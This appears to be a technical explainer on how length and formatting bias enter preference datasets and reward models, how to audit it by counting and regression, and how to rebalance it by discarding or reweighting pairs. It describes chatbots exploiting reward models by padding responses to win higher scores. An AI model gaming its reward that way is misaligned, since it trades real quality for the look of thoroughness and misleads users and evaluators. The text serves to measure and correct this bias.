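# Reweighting and rebalancing preference data to remove the influence of length and style on reward models

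## How surface features enter preference data and reward models

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score that predicts how much people will like the response. Developers use these scores to train chatbots on tasks where no program can check the answer, such as giving advice or summarising an article. The reward model learns from preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt and two responses, and an annotator has marked one response as preferred ("chosen") over the other ("rejected"). The annotator may be a paid rater, forum users who upvote answers, or another language model.

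In many of these datasets, the longer response wins more than half the time, and so does the one with more lists or bold text. Length and formatting are surface features, which a program can measure without judging the content. For example, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters and counts paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the double asterisks that produce bold text. A pair's feature gap is the value of a feature in one response minus its value in the other. Rebalancing means altering the dataset until the feature gap no longer predicts which response wins.

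### Pairs, scores and the loss

Reward models usually train on the Bradley–Terry loss, which for one pair is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

Here x is the prompt, y_c the chosen response, y_r the rejected one and r the score. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference in scores into a probability that the chosen response wins. Equal scores give a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69. If the chosen response leads by one point, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it trails by one point, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change the loss, because only the difference matters.

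In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the chatbot towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Best-of-n sampling, which takes less compute, generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Developers can also use the scores to select examples for further training.

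Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the chatbot as the baseline. Its loss has the same logistic form as a reward model's, so an imbalance in the pairs affects training in the same way.

Suppose a prompt asks how long to boil an egg for a runny yolk. One response reads "Six minutes, then into cold water." The other is sixty words long. It gives the same advice in bullet points, adds that an egg straight from the fridge needs another minute, and ends with two sentences about how versatile eggs are. The annotator picks the longer response. They may have found the fridge tip useful, thought the length and bullets looked more thorough, or both, but the label is the same in each case.

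When the better response in a pair is also the longer one, a reward model that scores quality and one that scores length can have the same loss. Suppose the score is a × quality + b × length, and the better response is one unit higher on both. The difference in scores is then a + b, and the loss is 0.31 whether the model rewards only quality (a = 1, b = 0), only length (a = 0, b = 1) or both equally (a = b = 0.5). If the better response is instead one unit shorter, the difference is a − b, and the loss is 0.31 for the quality model, 1.31 for the length model and 0.69 for the even split. If such pairs are scarce in the data, training does little to reduce b.

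Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions explain the same preference data, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from one that matters. Collecting more pairs of the same kind does not resolve the ambiguity.

### Where the correlation comes from

The most familiar explanation is that annotators prefer certain surface features. *ODIN* (2024) attributes chatbots' drift towards longer responses largely to human raters' preference for them. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), a developers' account of training a chatbot, describes a preference for "longer, well-structured responses", and *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that annotators may unconsciously take length as a sign of a comprehensive answer.

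A tilt toward long answers in the labels is weak evidence that annotators reward length itself, because the long answers may have been better. To separate the effect of a feature from that of quality, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest about the same. Three people then judged each of 100 such pairs per feature. Across length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, the human choices correlated slightly negatively with the exaggerated feature (−0.12 on average), so people do not, on the whole, reward padding when padding is all that differs. Some of the imbalance toward lists in the training data is probably a real preference, though. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators chose the response with lists 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had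 them, and in the controlled test the reward models' preference for lists was fairly close to people's.

AI judges have their own biases. The three commercial language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges differed most from human judges on length and vagueness. They also chose the flattering response roughly 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

Length can also track quality, because some good answers need to be long. A proof that shows its steps is longer than a bare result and more useful to most people who ask for a proof. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) accept that optimising for length may be legitimate when it goes with informativeness. *One Bias After Another* (2026) goes further, arguing that a mere spurious correlation is a poor explanation of length bias. Following earlier work, it splits the effect into a response's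 desirability and its information density. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) treat length as a confounder, a nuisance variable tied both to the content people care about and to the reward, and doubt that anyone can disentangle it completely.

The last source has nothing to do with anyone's judgement. It lies in how the two responses came to exist. Some datasets take the chosen response from a large model and the rejected one from a smaller model of the same family, and let model size stand in for a judge. Every habit that distinguishes the two models then predicts the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out by how much. Let p_c be the share of the larger model's responses that show some feature, and p_r the share for the smaller model. If the two models write independently, guessing the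 winner from that feature alone succeeds with probability

accuracy = ½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|

If the large model uses bullet points in 70% of its responses and the small one in 30%, checking only for bullets identifies which model wrote a response 70% of the time. Adding more pairs from the same two models does not weaken this pattern. The chosen response was longer in 81–87% of the pairs that Curci and colleagues generated from fixed Qwen and Gemma models, compared with 55% in the original dataset, which used many models and a judge. In pairs from OLMo 2 models, the figure was 44–48%. Chosen and rejected responses can still differ in formatting when their lengths are similar. On mathematics prompts, a simple classifier that used only formatting features, such as bold text and hash marks, distinguished chosen from rejected responses with an AUROC of 83% on one set of pairs and 100% on another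 (50% is chance). One of these sets came from OLMo 2 models and had hardly any length difference.

Drawing both responses from a varied pool of models weakens the effect, because the preferred response no longer always comes from the model with the habit. Some of the effect remains if stronger models also tend to write longer responses.

The prompts used to generate responses can also introduce surface features that predict which response is preferred. Singhal and colleagues describe a dataset, RLCD, whose rejected responses came from prompts with an added instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs". Self-training can strengthen a bias toward length. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) describes how a chatbot that labels its own responses learns from the long ones it prefers and writes longer responses in the next round, which adds the bias to its new training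 data.

A correction should remove the effects of annotators' preference for padding and of generators' habits, but keep the extra length that comes from a fuller answer. A count of how often the longer response wins combines all three, so a correction based on that count alone cannot separate them.

### From a slight edge to a strong dependence

A slight length imbalance in preference data can give much longer responses a large advantage. Suppose that a response 100 words longer than its rival wins 55% of the time. A reward model that fits this exactly gives 0.2 points for every 100 extra words, since σ(0.2) is about 0.55. If the score keeps rising in a straight line, a response 500 words longer gains a full point, which corresponds to a 73% chance of winning, even if the extra words add no substance. The straight line is a simplification. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward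 Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) fitted the actual curve and found a steep, nearly linear rise for short responses that flattens for longer ones and in some cases dips at the end.

Training can also push the weight on length above what the labels justify. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) derives how a surface feature gains weight in a simplified form of DPO that amounts to logistic regression on feature gaps. The same mathematics applies to a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features. At the first step of training, the weight on each feature moves in proportion to that feature's average gap between chosen and rejected responses, so if chosen responses are longer on average, the model starts to reward length immediately. Even when the average length gap is zero, a correlation between the length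 gap and the quality gap generally leaves length with a nonzero weight at the end of training. The paper shows that more data from the same source reduces the error due to sampling, but not the error that appears when length and quality are no longer correlated after deployment.

Real reward models are not linear, and they learn length much more easily than quality. When Singhal and colleagues tracked individual pairs through training, the models stayed close to undecided on most of them, and their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, largely followed length. Bharadwaj and colleagues found similar evidence in their rewritten pairs, where the exaggerated features correlated at −0.12 with human choices but at +0.36 with reward models' choices.

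The chatbot is then trained to raise its scores from the reward model, and it can produce responses unlike any in the dataset. The clearest example comes from WebGPT, a set of human-labelled answers to open-ended questions. The longer answer wins only 55.7% of the pairs, yet when Singhal and colleagues trained a chatbot with PPO against a reward model learned from this data, its average answer grew from 100 tokens (word fragments) to 230. When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. They also ran PPO with a reward based only on closeness to a longer target length. The resulting chatbot won 56% of simulated comparisons against the model before PPO, compared with 58% for the chatbot trained with the learned reward model.

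Checking a reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs does little to reveal whether it relies on surface features. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task and model size that differed only in their random seeds. Their accuracies on held-out pairs agreed to within about a percentage point, but models with different pretraining seeds picked a different best-of-16 response more than half the time. Averaging several reward models helped with errors that varied between them but not with errors they all shared, and summarisation models tuned on the human quality labels still became too verbose. If the training pairs are biased towards a surface feature, every reward model trained on them can be expected to share that bias.

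The fixed-generator data of Curci and colleagues show the DPO version of this effect. The chatbots learned to separate chosen from rejected responses with about 27% higher accuracy on single-generator pairs than on the judged dataset, but this did not make them more capable. One small OLMo 2 model gained an average of 4.8 points across four benchmarks from the judged data and lost 0.1 from the single-generator pairs. The comparison is indirect because the two datasets also differ in who decided the winner. When Curci and colleagues widened the pool to nine generators, still without a judge, the average score improved for three of the four chatbots but stayed well below the score from the judged data.

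### Changing the data in hand

*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) sorts existing remedies by where they act: on the training objective, the reward model, its internal representations or the training data. Within the last group there is a further line to draw, between altering the pairs one already has and writing new ones. One formula covers everything that can happen to existing pairs. Write d for the chosen score minus the rejected score in a pair, and let the total loss be the sum over all pairs of

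w × [−t log σ(d) − (1 − t) log σ(−d)]

Ordinary training sets w = 1 and t = 1 throughout, which gives back the Bradley–Terry loss.

Discarding sets the weight w to 0 for some pairs, chosen so that long and short responses win equally often among the rest. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) prepares for this by splitting its pairs according to whether the chosen response is the longer one. Weighting keeps every pair but varies w, so a pair won by the short response might count double and a typical pair half. Filtering also sets w to 0, but only for style-decided pairs, whose responses are equal in substance, and it does so whether or not long and short responses then win equally often. Relabelling keeps w the same and changes the label t. Setting t to 0 swaps the winner and loser, while setting it to ½ makes the pair a tie, so the loss is lowest when the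 two scores are equal.

Some methods write new pairs rather than reweight existing ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues add pairs in which the rejected response has exaggerated features, and Moya and colleagues add ties between responses of equal quality that differ in a surface feature. Other methods leave the data unchanged and modify the model or its loss. *ODIN* trains a reward model with two outputs, one meant to capture length and the other quality, and discards the length output before reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues train a small second model to capture the length signal, then discard that model. Zhao and colleagues fit the curve of reward against length and penalise the reward model for following it.

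Compared with these methods, adjusting the existing preference pairs takes less work because it requires no new text and leaves the reward model and its loss standard, apart from a multiplier or a changed label. However, someone has to name the surface feature beforehand, or at least recognise when style decides a pair. Reweighting also cannot balance a dataset in which the shorter response never wins.

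Balancing methods aim for a decorrelated dataset, in which knowing how much two responses differ in a feature does not help predict which one won. For a feature that is either present or absent, Curci and colleagues express this as a guessing accuracy of exactly ½, where the guesser flips a coin if the two responses match. Both responses can still be full of bullet points, as long as the bullets don't help predict the winner. For length, the condition has to hold at every size of gap. Suppose the longer response wins 70 of 100 pairs with a gap above 200 words, and 30 of 100 pairs with a smaller gap. The longer response wins half of all 200 pairs, but someone who knows the gap can guess right 70% of the time by picking the longer response when the gap is large and the shorter one when it is small. Opposite correlations can also cancel out between subjects, for example if responses with headers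 tend to win in mathematics and lose in code.

Decorrelation removes the relationship between length and preference across a dataset, regardless of why longer responses were preferred. *One Bias After Another* sets a different target for the reward model: length should not affect the reward when correctness is held fixed. Longer answers can then still score higher on average if they are more often correct. Fully decorrelating the dataset also removes whatever part of the length effect comes from longer answers being correct more often.

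## Measuring which surface features predict the winner

### Length agreement

The simplest check on a preference dataset is length agreement, the share of pairs in which the longer response was chosen. Length can be measured in words, characters or tokens, and pairs of equal length are excluded. At 50%, always guessing the longer response does no better than chance. The standard error in percentage points is roughly 50 divided by the square root of the number of pairs, which is 0.4 for 20,000 pairs and 3.5 for 200. Length agreement of 55% is therefore clear evidence of imbalance in a large dataset but weak evidence in a small subset.

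Singhal and colleagues found a length agreement of 55.7% for WebGPT, which has about 19,600 pairs. Agreement was 59.6% for Stack, which has 100,000 pairs of answers from technical forums and uses upvotes to decide the winner. It was 63.1% for RLCD, in which a language model wrote the two responses under opposite instructions. Zhao and colleagues report 58% for a test set of about 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues.

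These datasets are all several years old, and figures for newer ones are scarce. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) still cites Singhal and colleagues' range of 56–63% for open datasets. Curci and colleagues' 2026 measurements range from 44% to 87%, depending on which models wrote the pairs, so it is better to count in the dataset being used than to rely on a published range.

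The imbalance can differ with the size of the gap, so it helps to repeat the count for small, medium and large gaps. If most of the imbalance is among the large gaps, most of the correction has to happen there.

### Separating length from formatting

Long responses tend to have more bullet points, headers and bold text, so counting each feature separately gives misleading results. A logistic regression can estimate the effect of each feature while holding the others fixed. Call the two responses in a pair A and B, and let each g be the feature gap, A's value minus B's. The model is

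P(A wins) = σ(b₀ + b₁g_length + b₂g_bullets + b₃g_bold + …)

Each coefficient is the change in the log-odds of winning when its gap grows by one unit and the other gaps stay the same. Dividing each gap by its standard deviation before fitting makes the coefficients comparable. The effect of length on reward may level off (Zhao and colleagues' fitted curve flattens after about 100 tokens), so a second length term, such as the gap in log length, is worth adding.

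Most datasets store the chosen response first. If this order is kept, A always wins, and the regression can fit the data perfectly by raising b₀ without limit, which makes the other coefficients meaningless. Swapping A and B with probability 1/2 for each pair solves this. Each swap reverses the outcome and the sign of every gap. After the shuffle, b₀ should be close to zero, and a large value suggests a mistake in the code.

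Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs in which exactly one response uses bullet points. The response with bullets wins 620 of them, which looks like a clear preference for bullets. Splitting the pairs by length gives a different picture:

| Response with bullets is… | Pairs | Wins for bullets | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| longer | 700 | 490 | 70% |
| about the same length | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| shorter | 100 | 30 | 30% |
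| All pairs | 1,000 | 620 | 62% |

The longer response wins 70% of the time whether or not it is the one with bullets, and bullets make no difference between responses of equal length. A regression on bullets alone gives a coefficient of 0.49, which corresponds to a 62% win rate for the bulleted response. Adding a variable for which response is longer (+1, 0 or −1) gives coefficients of 0.85 for length and zero for bullets. Balancing this dataset on bullets would therefore discard pairs to correct for a preference the annotators didn't have.

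The matched group has 200 pairs, so the 95% interval on its 50% win rate runs from about 43% to 57%, and the data could still contain a mild preference for bullets. Narrowing the interval to three points either way would take a little over 1,000 matched pairs. If the response with bullets were longer in every pair, neither matching nor regression could separate the effects of the two features.

A regression can test only the features included in it. Analyses usually start with length and Markdown formatting (headers, lists and bold text), but some features that predict the winner are less obvious. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes one in RewardBench, a widely used test for reward models. On RewardBench's mathematics prompts, the preferred solution often puts the final result in a LaTeX box, while the rejected one puts it after the heading "# Answer". Reading a few dozen pairs from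 each source is a quick way to find such patterns.

The regression can also predict which response wins. Suppose that, on held-out pairs, always choosing the longer response is right 58% of the time, the regression on all surface features 64%, and a trained reward model 70%. Formatting then adds six points of accuracy over length alone, and the reward model, which also uses the content, adds only six more.

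The regression leaves out quality, so the length coefficient still includes any advantage that longer responses have from being better. For mathematics and code, adding a variable for which response is correct, based on known answers or unit tests, partly fixes this. The length coefficient then estimates the effect of length at fixed correctness, which is close to the target that *One Bias After Another* sets for reward models.

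### Breaking the result down

An average over the whole dataset can hide opposite imbalances. Suppose a dataset has 400 pairs with harmful prompts and 600 with ordinary ones. On harmful prompts the chosen response is usually a short refusal, so the longer response wins only 80 of the 400 pairs (20%). On ordinary prompts it wins 420 of the 600 (70%). Length agreement over all 1,000 pairs is therefore exactly 50%, but a reward model can still learn to favor long answers to ordinary questions and short answers to alarming ones. It would then score thorough answers too low when a harmless question merely sounds alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game.

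The count and the regression therefore need to be repeated for each source of pairs, each task and each type of prompt. The data usually includes the source, and a language model can label the task and prompt type. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected public preference pairs from more than 40 sources and had language models tag pairs by task category, how objective the preference was, and how controversial it was. They used these tags to keep their annotation varied, but the same tags would also work for an audit. Prompts that ask for a particular length ("in one sentence", "write a detailed report") should be grouped separately, because length is then part of following the instruction.

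Small groups produce false alarms. Testing 40 groups at the usual 5% level should flag about two as imbalanced by chance, so it makes sense to act only on groups that are large or show the same pattern in a second sample.

### Deciding whether a correlation is spurious

After the regression, an auditor knows which features predict the winner but not whether they should. Three kinds of evidence bear on that.

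In a matched-content comparison, people judge two versions of a response that differ only in style. Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs are an example. Formatting is easy to isolate because a language model can remove the Markdown without changing the words. Length is harder because cutting a response usually cuts content too. A fairer test pads the shorter response with restatements instead of trimming the longer one, and someone has to check that the padding adds no content.

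Another method is to have experts relabel a sample without seeing the original labels, instructing them to judge substance. The protocol of Liu, Zeng and colleagues is an example of careful labelling. Annotators had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code whose correctness was in question. They could consult language models but had to make the decision themselves.

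Suppose that length agreement is 60% and experts relabel 200 pairs that the longer response won and 200 that the shorter one won. They overturn 20% of the first group and 12% of the second. The corrected length agreement is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.12, or about 53%, plus or minus about four points. Most of the original ten-point excess over 50% came from labels that experts would reverse. Experts also make mistakes, and random mistakes pull the corrected figure towards 50%, so it is worth paying two experts to label some of the same pairs.

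The third kind of evidence concerns the prompt. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue that the right length depends on the question. They think people want a fuller answer when they write "explain to me like I'm five", but want to get to the point when they ask what gives garlic its spice. In their view, corrections that suppress length equally for every prompt lose accuracy because they ignore this difference. Zhao and colleagues concede a similar point about their own method, noting that people tend to rate thorough explanations above brief, vague ones in summarisation and open-ended question answering.

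Bu and colleagues' best evidence against a single length target for all prompts comes from SHP, a dataset of forum answers. The correlation between human ratings and answer length differed between forums on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. This doesn't show how much of each forum's preference is legitimate, because readers of legal advice might get more useful information from a longer answer or just find it more impressive.

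Their other comparison divides WebGPT into "length-sensitive" pairs, where the longer response won, and "length-neutral" pairs, where the shorter one did. Because this sorts pairs by outcome rather than by prompt, it cannot show which questions call for long answers. To find that out, a developer has to group the prompts before looking at the labels, then run the relabelling or matched-content test within each group.

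### Measuring the trained reward model

A dataset audit does not show how strongly a reward model will rely on a feature. Bu and colleagues report that length exploitation did not appear with every model and dataset in preliminary experiments. It is therefore worth training a reward model on the unmodified data and testing it before correcting anything.

For each prompt, Singhal and colleagues scored eight responses and computed the correlation between score and length, then averaged the correlations over prompts. Computing the correlation separately for each prompt matters because scores for different prompts are not comparable and some prompts need longer answers than others.

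| Dataset | Length agreement | Correlation of reward with length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 61.5% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 70% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 80% |

WebGPT has the smallest imbalance but the strongest correlation, plausibly because its labels are hard to predict, as the low accuracy suggests, and the model has little besides length to learn from. Three datasets are too few to confirm this explanation.

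The right value for this correlation may not be zero, because the longer of the eight responses may also be better. Bu and colleagues use a more direct test. They lengthen the chosen response and shorten the rejected one, measure accuracy, then do the reverse and take the difference between the two accuracies. They report only the absolute value of this difference, but its sign would show whether the reward model favours or penalises length.

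Another test, which needs no new responses, splits the held-out pairs by whether the chosen response is longer or shorter and reports accuracy for each group. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, an uncorrected Qwen2.5-7B reward model was right on 80.7% of the pairs with a longer chosen response and 56.9% of those with a shorter one. For Gemma2-9B the figures were 80.9% and 47.6%, the second slightly worse than chance. Bu and colleagues' failure rates on WebGPT imply an even wider gap, with accuracies of about 81% and 36%. Overall accuracy doesn't show this gap because the chosen response is longer in most pairs. The same split works for other features, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* applies it to exclamation marks.

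Some of the gap may reflect labelling errors. If annotators chose a short response by mistake more often than a long one, even a perfect reward model would score lower on the shorter-chosen pairs. Measuring the gap on a sample relabelled by experts reduces this problem, as does using a benchmark whose correct answers do not depend on taste.

### RM-Bench

The usual benchmark for this purpose is RM-Bench (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which has 1,327 prompts in chat, safety, mathematics and code, each with a correct and an incorrect response. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both responses, so a reward model cannot identify the correct one from differences in how two models write. In chat, the researchers induced GPT-4o to insert factual errors into good answers and had people verify the errors. In mathematics and code, they sampled repeatedly and kept one response that passed a correctness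 check and one that failed. In safety, the correct response refuses a harmful prompt but answers one that only sounds harmful. The harmful responses came from a different, uncensored model.

A correct answer and an incorrect one can differ by a single word. In one example, the correct answer explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the incorrect answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model scored the correct answer 4.48 and the incorrect one 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the incorrect answer raised its score to 4.66.

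Every response comes in three styles. The original is detailed and uses Markdown. GPT-4o then removed the formatting to make a detailed plain-text version, and summarised that to make a concise one. Combining three styles of correct response with three of incorrect response gives nine pairings:

| | Incorrect: concise | Incorrect: detailed, plain | Incorrect: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
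| **Correct: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed, plain** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The correct response has the more elaborate style in Easy pairings, the styles match in Normal pairings, and the incorrect response is more elaborate in Hard pairings. The score for each split is the average accuracy over its three pairings. A scorer that used only style would get 100% on Easy, about 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard. Its average would be 50%, the same as random guessing, so the gap between Easy and Hard is a much better measure of style bias than the average.

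| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (best average in 2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B trained on Skywork's 2024 data | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 |
| Skywork's V2 model (Qwen3, 8 billion parameters) | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 |
| Skywork's V2 model (Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters) | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 |
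| OpenRS (Qwen3-8B) | 96.6 | 94.1 | 86.2 | 92.4 |

The first two rows come from Liu, Yao and colleagues. The third comes from Wang and colleagues, who used the model in that row as the starting point for reweighting its training data. The rest come from *Open Rubric System* (2026), which introduced OpenRS, a language-model judge that works from written criteria. Another judge, in *Skill-RM* (2026), averages 91.5 with a 27-billion-parameter model and 84.2 with a much larger one.

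The best current systems have cut the gap between Easy and Hard from more than 40 points to about 10. SOLAR scores 12 points higher on Hard than on Easy, so it appears to favour the plainer response. A high Hard score alone therefore doesn't show that a model is unbiased. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* found that existing length corrections consistently raised Hard scores and lowered Easy ones.

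Small score differences between papers mean little, since InternLM2-20B scored 50.7% on Hard in the original paper and 62.8% in *Open Rubric System*. The length gap between styles also varies by subject. In chat, a correct answer averages 40 tokens in its concise form and 423 with Markdown, while in code the figures are 503 and 664, so the chat results test length bias far more severely. A tenfold cut must also remove information, so the concise and Markdown answers in chat differ in content as well as style. Detailed incorrect answers in chat are about 15% longer than correct ones of the same style, which gives reward models that penalise length a slight advantage on Normal.

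Liu, Yao and colleagues also checked whether RM-Bench scores predict how chatbots behave after training. Higher Hard accuracy in chat was associated with chatbots that depended less on style. Scores on mathematics, code and safety had a correlation of 0.55 with the chatbots' performance, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. The comparison used four reward models, and the 0.55 correlation is not statistically significant at the conventional level (p = 0.07).

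The Skywork scores suggest that training data can make a large difference. In Liu, Zeng and colleagues' comparison, a 2024 version of Skywork's reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B averages 64.7 on RM-Bench, and the V2 model of the same size and family averages 92.8. V2 uses only the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, on 26 million pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. The new pipeline changed the number of pairs, their sources and many of their labels together, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much of the gain came from weakening the link between style and winning.

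## Discarding pairs until short and long responses win equally often

The simplest way to balance a preference dataset is to throw away some of the pairs that the longer response won. The usual method treats each size of length gap separately:

1. Sort the pairs into bins by absolute length gap, for example up to 50 words, 51–150 words and more than 150 words. Keep every pair of equal length, because such pairs cannot teach a preference for length.
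2. In each bin, count the pairs that the longer response won (L) and those that the shorter response won (S).
3. Keep all of the smaller group and a random sample of the same size from the larger group.

The number of pairs left is twice the sum of min(L, S) over the bins. In the following example with 1,050 pairs, each cell gives longer wins / shorter wins:

| Length gap | Original | Totals balanced | Each bin balanced |
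|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 words | 180 / 220 | 120 / 220 | 180 / 180 |
| 51–150 words | 240 / 130 | 160 / 130 | 130 / 130 |
| Over 150 words | 210 / 70 | 140 / 70 | 70 / 70 |
| All | 630 / 420 | 420 / 420 | 380 / 380 |
| Pairs kept | 1,050 | 840 | 760 |

The "totals balanced" column shows a coarser version that ignores the bins and discards 210 of the 630 longer wins at random. This removes a third of the longer wins from every bin, including the first, where the shorter response already won more often. The longer response now wins 35% of the pairs with small gaps and 67% of those with large gaps. Picking the shorter response when the gap is small and the longer one otherwise is therefore right 62% of the time. It was right 64% of the time before any balancing, so the coarse version barely helps.

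The average length gap shows the same problem. If the gaps average 25, 100 and 300 words in the three bins, the chosen response is on average 50 words longer than the rejected one in the original data and 26 words longer after balancing the totals. Balancing each bin brings the average to zero. In the simplified setting that Moya and colleagues analysed, this average determines how much weight length gains in the first step of training. Balancing each bin discards 80 more pairs than balancing the totals, which seems worthwhile.

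### Bin width and lost pairs

Wide bins can hide some imbalance. If the longer wins in the top bin have an average gap of 320 words and the shorter wins an average of 220, the chosen responses in that bin are still 50 words longer on average than the rejected ones after balancing. Narrower bins reduce this imbalance but discard more pairs by chance. Even if neither side has a real advantage, a bin of n pairs usually splits unevenly, and balancing it discards about 0.8√n pairs on average. That is about 2.5% of a bin with 1,000 pairs and 25% of a bin with ten. Refitting the regression on surface features to the remaining pairs is a good way to check whether the bins were narrow enough.

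If length agreement, the share of pairs in which the longer response wins, is a, balancing can keep at most a fraction 2 × min(a, 1 − a) of the pairs. This limit is 89% for WebGPT, 81% for Stack and 74% for RLCD. It is 26% for the most lopsided of Curci and colleagues' single-generator datasets, where the chosen response was longer in 87% of pairs.

Discarding pairs also changes the mix of the data. In the example, pairs whose responses differ by more than 150 words fall from 27% of the data to 18%. If most of these pairs came from requests for essays or reports, the reward model will be trained on fewer of those requests. Comparing the share of each prompt type before and after balancing shows whether this has happened.

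Balancing can also raise the proportion of wrong labels. Suppose annotators mislabel 10% of pairs at random. In the top bin, about 23 of the 70 wins for shorter responses are mistakes, compared with about 5 of the 210 wins for longer ones. Keeping all 70 shorter wins and only 70 of the longer wins raises the error rate in that bin from 10% to about 18%. The error rate falls instead if annotators mostly err in favour of long responses, because discarding longer wins then removes a larger share of the mistakes. Having experts relabel some pairs from each group shows which case applies.

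Some prompt types need to be balanced separately. In the earlier example of 400 harmful and 600 ordinary prompts, short and long responses already win equally often overall, so balancing the whole dataset discards nothing. Balancing within each type keeps 160 pairs with harmful prompts and 360 with ordinary ones, or 520 of the 1,000.

Discarding 240 pairs from the harmful prompts may be a mistake, though, because the short response usually won there by refusing. Singhal and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a reward model trained on harmlessness data. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, which they thought unsurprising because a short refusal is often harmless. Discarding most of the refusals would weaken the reward model's preference for refusing harmful requests, so a developer may prefer to keep them and accept some length bias on harmful prompts.

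### Partial balancing

Full balancing overcorrects if longer responses really are better more often than shorter ones. If expert relabelling suggests that the longer response is really better in 53% of pairs, a developer can aim for 53% instead of 50%. To reach a target share t, the developer keeps all S pairs that the shorter response won and S × t/(1 − t) of the pairs that the longer response won. In the bin with 210 longer wins and 70 shorter wins, a 53% target means keeping 79 longer wins instead of 70.

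Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single*, use a formula that sets the target automatically. They divide the pairs into two groups, depending on whether the chosen response is at least as long as the rejected one. If f₊ is the share of pairs in the longer-chosen group and f₋ the share in the other, the new share of longer-chosen pairs is

exp(f₊/τ) / (exp(f₊/τ) + exp(f₋/τ)) = σ((f₊ − f₋)/τ)

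The temperature τ controls how far the split moves. For a dataset with a 63/37 split, f₊ − f₋ is 0.26, which gives:

| Temperature | Longer chosen / shorter chosen |
|---|---|
| 5 | 51.3 / 48.7 |
| 2 | 53.2 / 46.8 |
| 1 | 56.5 / 43.5 |
| 0.5 | 62.7 / 37.3 |
| 0.25 | 73.9 / 26.1 |
| 0.1 | 93.1 / 6.9 |

For this dataset, a temperature of about 0.49 leaves the split unchanged, and any lower temperature makes the imbalance towards longer responses worse. A temperature of 0.5 or above never increases the imbalance, whatever the starting split.

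Reaching a 56.5/43.5 split from 10,000 pairs means keeping all 3,700 pairs in which the shorter response won and about 4,800 in which the longer one won. This leaves 8,500 pairs, compared with 7,400 for an even split. Zhang and colleagues trained their reward models on only 30% of the pairs, which would be 3,000 of the 10,000 here. There are enough pairs of both kinds to give those 3,000 any reasonable split without shrinking the training set further.

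The formula uses only two groups, so it has the same weakness as balancing the totals. Applying it within each bin is a natural fix. At a temperature of 1, this keeps about 869 of the 1,050 pairs in the earlier example, and someone who knows the gap can guess the winner 56% of the time. Partial balancing keeps about 109 more pairs than full balancing, but nearly half of the original predictability remains.

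Zhang and colleagues' ablations, experiments that remove parts of a method to see what each contributes, do not show how much the balanced sampling helps. They use their reward models to select training data for a chatbot, and they also include a length penalty in the reward models' loss. One ablation removes both the sampling and the penalty. With 30% of the data selected, removing both lowers a Llama chatbot's average score against a baseline from 1.24 to 1.19, where 1 means that the two are equally good. This difference is small, since the scores vary by about 0.06 between test sets.

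When the selected share rises to 40% or 50%, the version without either correction scores slightly higher than the full method, with 1.26 against 1.23 at 40% and 1.27 against 1.22 at 50%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to a judge that tends to favour longer responses. They report that the full method still leads on a length-adjusted win rate.

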